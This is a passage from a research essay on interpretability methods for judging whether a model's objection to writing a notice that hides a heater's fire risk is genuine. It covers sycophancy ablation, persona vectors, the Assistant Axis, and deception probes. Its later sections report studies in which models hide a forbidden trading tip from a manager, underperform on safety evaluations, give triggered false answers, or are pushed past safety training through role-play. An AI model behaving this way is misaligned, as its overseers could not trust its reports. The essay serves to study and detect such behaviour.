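Even if removing a direction works, it may also remove the model's agreement with the employee when the employee is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* suggests it may be possible to separate this agreement from agreement with false claims. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Steering along the direction for false claims changed agreement with them by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest side effect averaged 1.0 point.

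However, the two kinds of agreement in that experiment differ in whether the user's claim is true, so the direction may partly represent truth. When an employee says that a task feels off, no similarly simple fact separates deferential agreement from genuine agreement.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with a direction built from replies that agreed and replies that disagreed, and got a less selective result. Users stated both sides of each topic to the model, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also reduced agreement with plainly true statements by 14%. Testing only false statements would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with those even without steering. An assessor who used such a direction on the heater request could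 suppress the model's agreement with a justified worry.

Different kinds of deference may also look alike in a model's replies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree with people in three modes: out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, a probe identified the mode from the activations without error, while a classifier given only the text of the replies was right 57.8% of the time. Without any such prompt, the model's activations were closest to conflict avoidance in 84.7% of situations, but its replies most often resembled approval-seeking. A warm or flattering tone in an objection is therefore weak evidence of what kind of deference, if any, produced it.

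Each mode had its own prompt, so the probe could have separated the modes perfectly by detecting differences in wording. Jain and colleagues also induced the modes through the situations alone, and a probe still identified them 96.7% of the time, but the text differed there too. More important for an ablation test, adding the directions for a mode to a neutral run reproduced between 40% and 98% of the mode's effect, but removing them from a run in that mode changed less than 7% of it. If the heater objection persisted after a similar removal, the model might still be deferring to the user in a way the removal didn't affect.

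*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model towards a character who disagrees reduces sycophancy. It used ready-made persona vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, on philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion. It measured sycophancy as the logit of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus the logit of the other answer. On average, the persona vectors reduced this difference by 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and by 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. They were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built vector. But random vectors of the same size also had a considerable effect on Qwen, so part of the reduction there may have come from disturbing the model.

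Critical-role vectors are a poor choice for the heater test because they can cause the very disagreement the assessor is trying to explain. In one of Kelkar and colleagues' examples, the sceptic vector made Gemma write "I must respectfully disagree" to a user, but Gemma still picked the same answer when forced to choose between the two. A model steered this way might object to the notice in similar words even if it had no objection before.

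### From factual answers to values

The evidence for opinion heads comes from asking fairly small models factual questions. With such questions, the assessor can find out what the model answers without pressure, check that answer against the truth, and count a departure as an error. The heater objection concerns a value judgement, and the model is likely to be larger. Deference would also lead the model to disagree with the request rather than agree with a mistake.

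Models seem to defer more on questions of value than on questions of fact. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 3,000 factual questions and about 3,000 subjective ones, including everyday moral dilemmas. All six followed suggestions in the prompt more often on the subjective questions. Part of this difference is expected, since it is reasonable to give other people's views more weight when there is no established answer.

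Whether the same internal mechanism is responsible seems to depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared conversations in which a model gave in to a false claim with ones in which it abandoned a neutral position and endorsed the user's opinion. They trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other:

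| Model | Trained and tested on opinions | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Cosine of the two steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.11 |

The first two columns of figures are AUROCs. In Gemma, a probe trained on factual sycophancy detected opinion sycophancy almost as well as a probe trained on opinion sycophancy. In Llama, the factual probe did little better than chance. Steering showed the same contrast. Llama's opinion direction changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while its factual direction changed it by only 19. Llama-3.1-8B is also the model in which Chen and colleagues studied opinion heads most closely, so an assessor can't assume that those heads would carry the employee's unease about a task. However, the probes used the end of the model's reply, so the two kinds of sycophancy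 could still share the early heads that register an opinion.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests this more directly by disabling heads that sycophancy and lying have in common and measuring agreement with users' opinions on 200 prompts in each of four models. The shifts were small, and in the two models where the heads did affect agreement, they did so in opposite directions. In a 70-billion-parameter model, other pathways seemed to compensate when a small fraction of the heads was disabled. An ablation developed on facts may therefore not consistently change agreement with opinions. Chen and colleagues suspect that these heads track truthfulness more than the user's opinion, so the result does not rule out other heads that track the user's opinion on value judgements.

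The ethics of zoos stood out in Buchan's experiment. Llama agreed with users 73% of the time when they took one side and 87% when they took the other. By that measure it was plainly sycophantic, and Buchan's formula predicted that steering would cut its agreement by 72%, but the actual reduction was 24%. He suggests that replies that look deferential might come from a trained value. Evidence from a single topic is tentative, but it is a reason to be careful about calling a heater objection deferential just because the model's replies vary with the user.

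*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) provides a better design for value judgements. The model reads a first-person account and judges whether the narrator acted wrongly. The researchers test every account with both verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", inserting one at a time into the model's previous turn, so they don't need to know which is correct. They then add either a line of pressure or a neutral line from the user. The neutral line shows how often the model would abandon an inserted verdict without pressure.

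### A protocol for the defect notice

To adapt the test of Chen and colleagues, the assessor needs a verdict short enough to measure. The prompt can end with the start of a reply that the model completes with one of two letters, one meaning that the task is acceptable and the other that it is objectionable. The request with a neutral remark then replaces the plain prompt, and the request with the uneasy remark replaces the opinion prompt. Swapping the meanings of the two letters gives the label-swapped prompt.

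The heater request may be a bad place to look for the heads. If the model objects whatever the employee says, Δ hardly changes between the neutral and uneasy versions, so the normalised difference has a denominator close to zero. The assessor should locate the heads on other workplace requests where an uneasy remark changes the verdict, and confirm them on a held-out set. They should run the heater request only after the list of heads is fixed.

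The assessor should repeat the search with several kinds of remark: an explicit opinion ("I think this is wrong"), vague unease, distress, and "Are you sure?" after the model has agreed to write the notice. If the searches find different heads, the assessor can ablate each group separately and then all together.

The heads must also respond to the remark but not to the danger. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) provides a way to measure this. For each pair of prompts, it calculates what share of the total effect of all heads comes from a chosen set. It then divides the set's average share on pairs that differ in moral content by its average share on pairs about other norms. The assessor could instead compare pairs that differ in the remark with pairs that differ in the danger. If the opinion heads account for 30% of the total effect in the first case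 and 5% in the second, the ratio is 6. A ratio near 1 would mean that the heads also respond to the danger, and ablating them might remove the evaluation along with the deference.

For the one-letter verdict, the assessor can patch in the heads' outputs from the neutral run at the last token. For a full reply, the heads have to stay disabled throughout, because the model can attend to the employee's remark again at every token it writes. The assessor can disable them by setting their outputs to zero or to their average on neutral prompts. If the model reasons first, the assessor should record a verdict before and after the reasoning, because Feng and colleagues found that a model's leaning towards the suggested answer could change while it reasoned.

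Several control runs are necessary:

- The assessor disables the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.
- The ablated model judges matters of taste on which it used to agree with both sides, such as tea and coffee. If it still agrees with both, the ablation has not removed deference.
- The ablated model receives the dangerous request with a neutral remark. Its rate of objection should stay about the same, just as accuracy on plain questions did for Chen and colleagues.
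- The ablated model answers questions about the request: what is wrong with the heater, what the notice leaves out, and what a customer who read it would believe.

The last of these matters most when an objection disappears, because a model that can no longer work out that the notice hides a fire risk has no reason to object to it.

### Interpreting the outcomes

The invented figures below give the percentage of replies in which four models object to the dangerous request:

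| Model | Employee's remark | No ablation | Opinion heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Uneasy | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| E | Uneasy | 80 | 15 | 78 |
| F | Uneasy | 80 | 15 | 20 |
| G | Approving | 10 | 75 | 12 |

Model D still objects after the ablation. If the ablation did stop the model from agreeing with both sides on matters of taste, the objection probably doesn't depend on the employee's view through the ablated heads. The view could still influence the objection through pushback heads or a backup route. A refusal habit would also survive the ablation, since it doesn't need the user's encouragement. The result is therefore evidence against deference, but it doesn't establish that the model evaluated the task as bad.

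Model E's objection mostly disappears when the heads are disabled, and disabling random heads makes no difference. If the model still understands the request and responds as before to the neutral version, deference is the likely explanation. But disabling the heads removes everything they carry, including any information in the remark. The employee's remark might have led the model to look more closely at the notice and find the danger. To test this, the assessor can compare how the model responds to an employee who has read the safety report and to one who has only seen the title of the assignment. A model that treats the remark as evidence should respond more to the first employee.

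That comparison needs a baseline, since models do not weigh sources sensibly even on factual questions. Wang and colleagues found that users' claims to be beginners or professors changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and that "they believe" had less influence than "I believe". But Feng and colleagues found that a suggestion from a Stanford professor had more influence than one from the user. If a model objects less when the unease is attributed to an absent colleague, it may be giving less weight to third-person opinions in general. To check for this, the assessor should make the same change of speaker in the harmless short-cord request.

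Model F shows why the assessor also needs to disable random heads. Its objection disappears whichever heads the assessor disables, so the ablation has probably damaged something the model needs to judge or discuss the request. The result gives no information about deference.

Model G writes the dangerous notice for an employee who says the assignment seems fine, but usually declines once the heads are ablated. The natural reading is that the model registered something wrong with the task but deferred to the employee's approval. This objection would be better evidence of an evaluation than an ordinary one, because nothing the employee said invites it. The assessor should check whether the ablated model also objects to the short-cord notice, since that would suggest the ablation makes it object to everything. The case would be stronger if the dangerous notice scored low on the preference vector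 before the ablation.

An objection might also appear after the ablation when the remark was uneasy, if some of the disabled heads had been working against the user's view. Chen and colleagues found heads whose effect under a stated opinion was the opposite of their effect under bare doubt. If an objection does appear, the assessor should ablate the heads one at a time before drawing any conclusion about deference.

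The written reply and the one-letter verdict may also not match. If the model stops writing that it objects but still chooses "objectionable", the ablation has changed what it expresses but not its judgement. If it keeps the wording of the objection but chooses "acceptable", the wording may come from a habit or a role. The model's reasoning can also hint at how the user's opinion affected it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes cases in which models under a user's influence stopped arguing from principles such as fairness and treated the user's preference as settling the moral question. If Model E's reasoning about the heater cites the employee's discomfort before the ablation and the risk to customers afterwards, the user's view had been shaping its reasons as well as its decision.

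## Checking which persona is objecting

Even with the employee's opinion removed, a model may object because it is playing a role. A model playing a whistleblower, for example, might object to the heater notice because a whistleblower would. A model can drift into a role over a long conversation, even if the prompt doesn't assign one. To check which character is objecting, an assessor can compare the model's activations with those it shows when playing known characters.

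### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait or role. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one from only a trait and its description. The model answers the same questions under opposing system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, one to show the trait and the other not to. An AI judge then scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. In one adaptation, *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the model answered 40 questions three times each, and the judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence. The vector is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that do not, with activations first averaged over all tokens in each answer.

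The judge is necessary because a model may not follow the instruction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B refused to produce any examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left one side of the subtraction empty.

For the heater notice, an assessor could build a vector for moralising from two prompts, one telling the model to point out ethical failings and the other telling it never to mention them. The assessor has to read the vector before the reply begins, because during the objection the vector would respond to the moralising text itself. Anthropic tested this kind of early reading on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The vector's activity before the reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. *Neural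 Transparency* (2025) likewise found that persona scores rose linearly with the trait level specified in the system prompt.

In both cases the prompt described the trait, so the vectors may partly have detected the instruction. The heater request contains no instruction to moralise, so before relying on the vector, the assessor should check that it predicts moralising replies to ordinary requests under a single, neutral system prompt.

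Steering with a persona vector can also give a misleading null result. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models and called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. "Ethical" was natural in both models. An assessor who added an "ethical" vector and saw no change in the objection might conclude that the trait was irrelevant, when the model was already showing it about as strongly as it could.

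### The Assistant Axis

Testing one trait at a time requires guessing which character might be objecting. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead maps many characters at once in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge separated replies that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI. The researchers averaged the activations in each group to get role vectors, and did the same for the default assistant's replies.

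They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, depending on the model. The first component was much the same in all three models. Fantastical characters were at one end and the default assistant was almost at the other, 0.03 from the end on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles. On the next nine components, the assistant was at least 0.27 from either end.

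The Assistant Axis itself is a simpler difference:

a = mean activation of the default assistant − mean activation of fully adopted roles

At the middle layer, the axis's cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to fully adopt a role. When told to act as an economist, Qwen still described itself as a language model without steering, but claimed to have been born in São Paulo after steering.

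The roles nearest the assistant's end of the axis include evaluator, examiner, reviewer and consultant, whose work often involves finding fault. A model playing an ethics adviser could therefore have nearly the same position as the default assistant, which would make the two hard to distinguish using the axis alone. The assessor should also build vectors for the roles that might produce the objection, such as ethics adviser, consumer-safety officer and whistleblower.

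### Drift in the conversations where objections arise

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track models over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model writing the user's messages. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed near the default while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or asked philosophical questions about AI. The pattern held for all three models tested, regardless of which of three models played the user.

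Objections are likely to come up in the conversations that cause drift. An employee who is uneasy about hiding a fire risk may also say that they are afraid of losing their job. Anyone who wants to know whether the model means its objection will probably ask about its inner states. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on itself were among those that caused the most drift, so asking "Do you actually mind writing this?" may change which persona answers. An assessor should record the objection and its activations before asking the model anything about itself.

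A model can drift without a long build-up. A regression on the text of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. They identified features that separate the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or a story. When users expressed strong emotions, these features sometimes became active even though nobody had requested a role, and the assistant's replies turned theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

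A model's earlier replies can also affect which persona is speaking. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. They shifted the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, but changed nothing else, including the text. When asked who it was in ten trials each way, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the shift and a language model with it. The result comes from one conversation with one model, but it suggests that a character can persist because the model attends to its own past replies. Repeating the heater request in a new conversation removes that influence.

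The stability that Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations may not hold for long working sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in extended sessions where models worked on code as agents. It tested 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost immediately, and one barely changed. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary did not reliably undo the drift. An assistant that has been drafting company notices all day may therefore have drifted even if nobody has said anything emotional.

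### Comparing the objection with ordinary replies

A position on the Assistant Axis means little without a reference group. The assessor can collect a few hundred replies to ordinary business requests from the same model, average the activations over each reply's tokens, and measure each average along the axis. The distance of the heater objection from the mean, in standard deviations, shows how unusual it is:

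z = (position of the objection − mean position of ordinary replies) / standard deviation of ordinary replies

In the invented example below, ordinary replies have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4:

| Replies | Mean position | z |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business replies | 30 | 0 |
| Ordinary refusals | 32 | 0.5 |
| Heater objection, new conversation | 29 | −0.25 |
| Heater objection, after an emotional conversation | 18 | −3 |
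| Other replies in emotional conversations | 19 | −2.75 |

In a new conversation, the objection is well within the ordinary range. After an emotional conversation, it is far outside that range, but so are replies that contain no objection. In that case, the position reflects the conversation more than the objection.

Refusals need their own row because refusing may itself look assistant-like. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis, some refused slightly more often. If the objection is at the same position on the axis as other refusals, that may be because the model is refusing, and the position may reveal little about the character.

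The measurement must also cover the right tokens. Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen's replies near the default but did not alter the user's turns. At the user's tokens, the readings were almost identical to those from an unaltered conversation in which the model had drifted. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user at those tokens. A low reading at the employee's remark could therefore reflect the employee rather than the model.

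To test whether the objection depends on drift, the assessor can use activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed to keep a model near its default character. It sets a floor τ for the activation's component along the axis. If a is the axis scaled to length one, then:

x′ = x − a · min(x · a − τ, 0)

If τ = 30 and the component is 18, the minimum is −12, so capping adds 12a and raises the component to 30. If the component is already 33, the minimum is 0 and capping changes nothing. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

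The capping floor that worked best was close to the default assistant's average. Many ordinary replies would fall below it, so it does not separate normal replies from abnormal ones. The assessor should use capping only as an intervention and judge what is normal by comparison with the reference group.

If the heater objection survives capping, it probably does not depend on the model's drift from its default character. If it disappears, the drifted character may have been its source. Capping could also create an objection by making the model more inclined to refuse, so the assessor should also apply it to the harmless short-cord request.

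### Whether a role changes what the model treats as true

If the objection does come from a role, the model might only be speaking the character's lines, or it might represent the task differently while it plays the part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the same question for factual beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as that a luminous ether carries light, and 120 that the person would have rejected, on matched topics. Since both sets are false, a truth probe that separates them must be responding to something other than whether the claims are true by modern knowledge.

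The researchers' simplest methods for creating the characters were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts placed in the conversation. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. A more involved method, Open Character Training, trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

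They scaled the truth probe so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They then had each model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and separately asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
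|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row's probe score comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider set of topics.

A system prompt alone made Llama identify as the character in every reply but changed the truth representation little. The same was true of light fine-tuning. When challenged about the ether, the model fine-tuned as Darwin stayed in character but withdrew the claim, saying he was "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty.

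The roles did have some effect. Under every method, the probe's scores for false claims the character would have believed held up better than those for matched claims the character would have rejected. After light fine-tuning, the believed claims averaged 0.43, not far below the midpoint between false and true. Training had raised that average by only 0.05, from about 0.38, so the probe had already scored these plausible errors as less than clearly false. It may therefore partly measure plausibility, a limitation that Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

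Sturgeon and colleagues also read the probe with each claim placed in the user's turn. Beckmann and Butlin found that the model's own character has little influence on the Assistant Axis there, so this placement could have hidden an effect of the role. But the results changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the model's own turn instead.

For the heater notice, these findings apply best to the factual claim. A model prompted to act as a safety officer probably represents much the same facts about the heater as the default assistant does, but its evaluation could change with the role, just as scores on the preference vector changed under the evil persona.

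The assessor can adapt the behavioural tests more directly. After the model objects, the assessor can challenge the objection and separately ask which of three draft notices the company should send. A model that treats the danger as a reason to object should choose the draft that discloses it. If the model gives way to the challenge, the result is harder to interpret, because asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. The assessor should therefore use the same challenge on objections the model makes as the default assistant, and compare how often it retracts them. In the role-play study, the lightly fine-tuned characters defended true claims 64.9% of the time, far more often than false ones, so a general habit of giving in does not fully explain their retractions.

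### When the direction changes with the character

The truth and preference readings assume that a direction means the same thing whichever character the model plays. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tested this by extracting trait vectors from the model as the default assistant and as other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed between characters. These differences were consistent across traits and characters, and they matched differences in how well probes worked and in what effects steering had.

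Training a character can change directions even more. Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth probes trained before and after Open Character Training and found an average cosine of 0.40 at one layer of Llama. For emergent misalignment, the cosine was about 0.58. They therefore retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model. For characters created by a prompt, they kept the original probe because the model's weights had not changed. The trait-vector result is a reason to test that choice, since a prompt alone changed those directions.

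This makes probes less reliable where an assessor most needs them. If the heater objection comes from a character far from the default, a low score on a probe built from the default assistant could mean that the character evaluates the task negatively, or that the probe no longer measures evaluation. A high score is no more reliable. To fix this, the assessor can rebuild the probe while the model plays that character, test it on tasks left out of training, and report the cosine similarity between the two probes.

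That is feasible for a role that a prompt can reproduce, such as consumer-safety officer, but much harder for a character that emerged over thirty turns of conversation. The assessor could replay the conversation up to the objection and add different tasks at the end, but each added task may pull the model back towards its default persona. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information. Several requests for ordinary explanations returned it to the assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

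### Whether anything besides the persona could object

So far, "the model objects" and "the character objects" have meant the same thing, but they may differ. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. An AI assistant's behaviour would then depend mainly on that character's traits. Part of the evidence is that models represent the Assistant with many of the same features they use for people in their training text. The Assistant Axis also exists in pretrained models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

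The researchers are less sure that the Assistant is the whole story, and they describe several views of what else there could be. The last column applies each view to the heater notice:

| View | What exists besides the Assistant | Possible source of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals of its own | The Assistant's values |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | A switch to a character who objects to such requests |
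| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The Assistant's values, or the actor's aims |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | The expected next event in a story about a corporate cover-up |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | An agent with alien goals behind the Assistant | That agent's reasons for having the Assistant object |

On the router view, a model could object consistently even if no single character evaluated the request and changed course. Training may only have taught the model to switch to a more critical character when a request shows signs of corporate deceit. The assessor can look for such a switch by comparing persona readings on the dangerous and harmless versions of the notice. If only the dangerous version activates the whistleblower vector, the switch may explain the objection. But evaluating the request could itself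 have caused the switch, so the assessor would need to find out which came first.

Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows preferences when it isn't writing as the Assistant. They wrote an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one Claude likes and one it dislikes. In one version, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a water supply. Claude continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the liked task held across 50 variants. The pretrained model behind Claude typically gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

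The Assistant's preferences evidently affect text it is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues can explain this under several of the views, for instance if the Assistant's traits carry over to every character. In a LessWrong post, Dumas favours the idea that the Assistant has some power over the simulator that runs it. A test using the heater example would let a coin flip decide between the notice that hides the danger and the short-cord notice, with heads and tails swapped in half the runs. If the results showed an aversion to the notice that hides the danger, that would suggest the preference is not confined to the Assistant's habits of reply, though it would not show what holds the preference.

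A model may also object because it predicts that its character would. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this by training Qwen on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief. If the model only predicts its character, it should state the falsehood when told that it is Qwen3, but not when told that it is Claude. Qwen showed this pattern to a moderate extent for harmless errors about biochemistry, but much less for errors that could hurt the user. The researchers conclude that the model is mostly well described as being the character rather than predicting it. They also note that "You are Qwen3" may have worked as an instruction to act out the documents.

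Predicted objections remain a concern. A model could object to the heater notice partly because it read in training that AI assistants like itself object to deception. The low uptake of harmful beliefs suggests that such descriptions don't simply override what the character values, but nobody has tested this with objections. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that it objects to harmless replacement-cord notices, and see whether it starts objecting to them.

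Beckmann and Butlin also ask what would hold the mental states if these systems had any. They consider the model running through a whole conversation, the part of that conversation with one persona, and the mechanisms behind a persona wherever it appears. Suppose the model agrees to write the notice, drifts into another persona, and then objects. On the first view, one mind has changed its position, while on the second, the agreement and the objection belong to different minds and are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. An assessor doesn't have to choose between these views, but should record the persona along with each answer before counting a reversal as inconsistency.

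### What a default-persona reading supports

If the heater objection falls within the ordinary range on the Assistant Axis, the vectors for ethics adviser and whistleblower show little activity, and the objection persists under capping and in a new conversation, role-play is an unlikely explanation, at least for the roles the assessor tested. The objection then comes from the character the developer trained and users normally meet, so it is more relevant to how the model will behave elsewhere.

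The default assistant could still be objecting out of habit. When Lu and colleagues asked models harmful questions in their default character, without any role-play, the models gave harmful replies only 0.5–4.5% of the time. Because reliable refusal is part of that character, a refusal habit would produce a normal reading on the axis. Deference would too, because the default assistant also tends to agree with users. The axis measures how close the model is to its usual self, not how it reached a verdict.

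The default assistant may also have little settled character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from many inconsistent descriptions. If so, two objections from the default assistant may have little in common. But Open Character Training changed Llama's truth representation more than a prompt did, and developers train the default assistant far more heavily than that, so its values may be more deeply embedded in the model. The role-play experiments do not test this, because they measured beliefs that differ from the default assistant's.

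An unusual reading does not discredit an objection either. Danilov and colleagues found that the characters a model plays share many internal features with the assistant. At each layer, between 24 and 44 of the selected features were active for both, compared with one to seven shared by the assistant and the characters in stories the model wrote. An objection the model voices in a role may therefore draw on the same evaluation the assistant would use.

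Testing the model in a role that should not object provides better evidence than testing it in its default persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model complied when researchers had induced the character more deeply. The assistant's refusal was out of character, so the role can't explain it. The assessor can tell the model to act as a copywriter who is loyal to the heater company and never questions a brief, then use the role vector to confirm that it has taken on the role. If the model still objects to hiding the danger but writes the short-cord notice without complaint, the objection comes from something the role did not replace.

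## Applying deception and honesty probes to a stated objection

An objection can come from the default assistant and still be insincere, if the model represents the task as acceptable. One possible test is a deception probe, which researchers train to separate a model's lies from its honest statements. But nearly all the evidence for these probes comes from lies about facts, identity or knowledge, so it may not apply to "I don't want to write this", which is a report of an attitude.

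### How researchers train a deception probe

Much of the later work builds on a method that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Each pair of training examples shares a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." The system prompt in one example reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers write the statement into the model's reply, so both replies are identical. They also discard the activations at the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false. This leaves the probe to learn the effect of the instruction, which they take to be an intention to deceive.

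The probe scores a new reply by averaging its output over the reply's tokens, and it flags the reply if the average exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. In role-play scenarios, it caught 96% of the lies.

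That last figure came from a wrongly set cutoff. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the cutoff from individual tokens pooled across replies, instead of from each reply's average. With the cutoff corrected and the probe's weights unchanged, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. Anyone who reports whether a probe flagged an objection should therefore also report how they chose the cutoff.

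The training prompts matter even more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B while varying the prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. A probe built from one pair of prompts therefore tests for one version of deception, and an insincere objection may not resemble that version.

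### What counts as a lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote themselves. On their definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. An honest mistake is not a lie on this definition, and a lie does not require any plan to mislead someone. The collection has seven datasets:

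| Dataset | How the lie arises |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A system prompt tells the model to deceive a user who asks whether a statement is true |
| Convincing game | The model tries to convince a user of something that contradicts its usual description of itself |
| Insider trading | The model, acting as a trading bot, uses a forbidden tip and hides this from its manager |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question after the user states a harmful purpose |
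| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to such a question |
| Gender secret | A model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it |
| Soft trigger | A model trained to answer falsely does so when a certain kind of phrase appears |

Researchers now often test new detectors on these lies. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three of the datasets to compare detectors with different levels of access to a model.

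Labelling a reply as a lie requires a claim about what the model believes at that moment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often cannot support such a claim. A prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change the model's belief. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, so they concluded that its belief about its identity had probably changed. Other apparent lies are attempts to follow awkward instructions. Gemma 3 27B, told to answer a hazardous question with a single letter, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive the user.

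Some labels are also wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check Llama's replies in the harm-pressure choice dataset, and it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. In some of these cases, Llama may have answered correctly when the answer key was wrong.

### The factual claim and the evaluation

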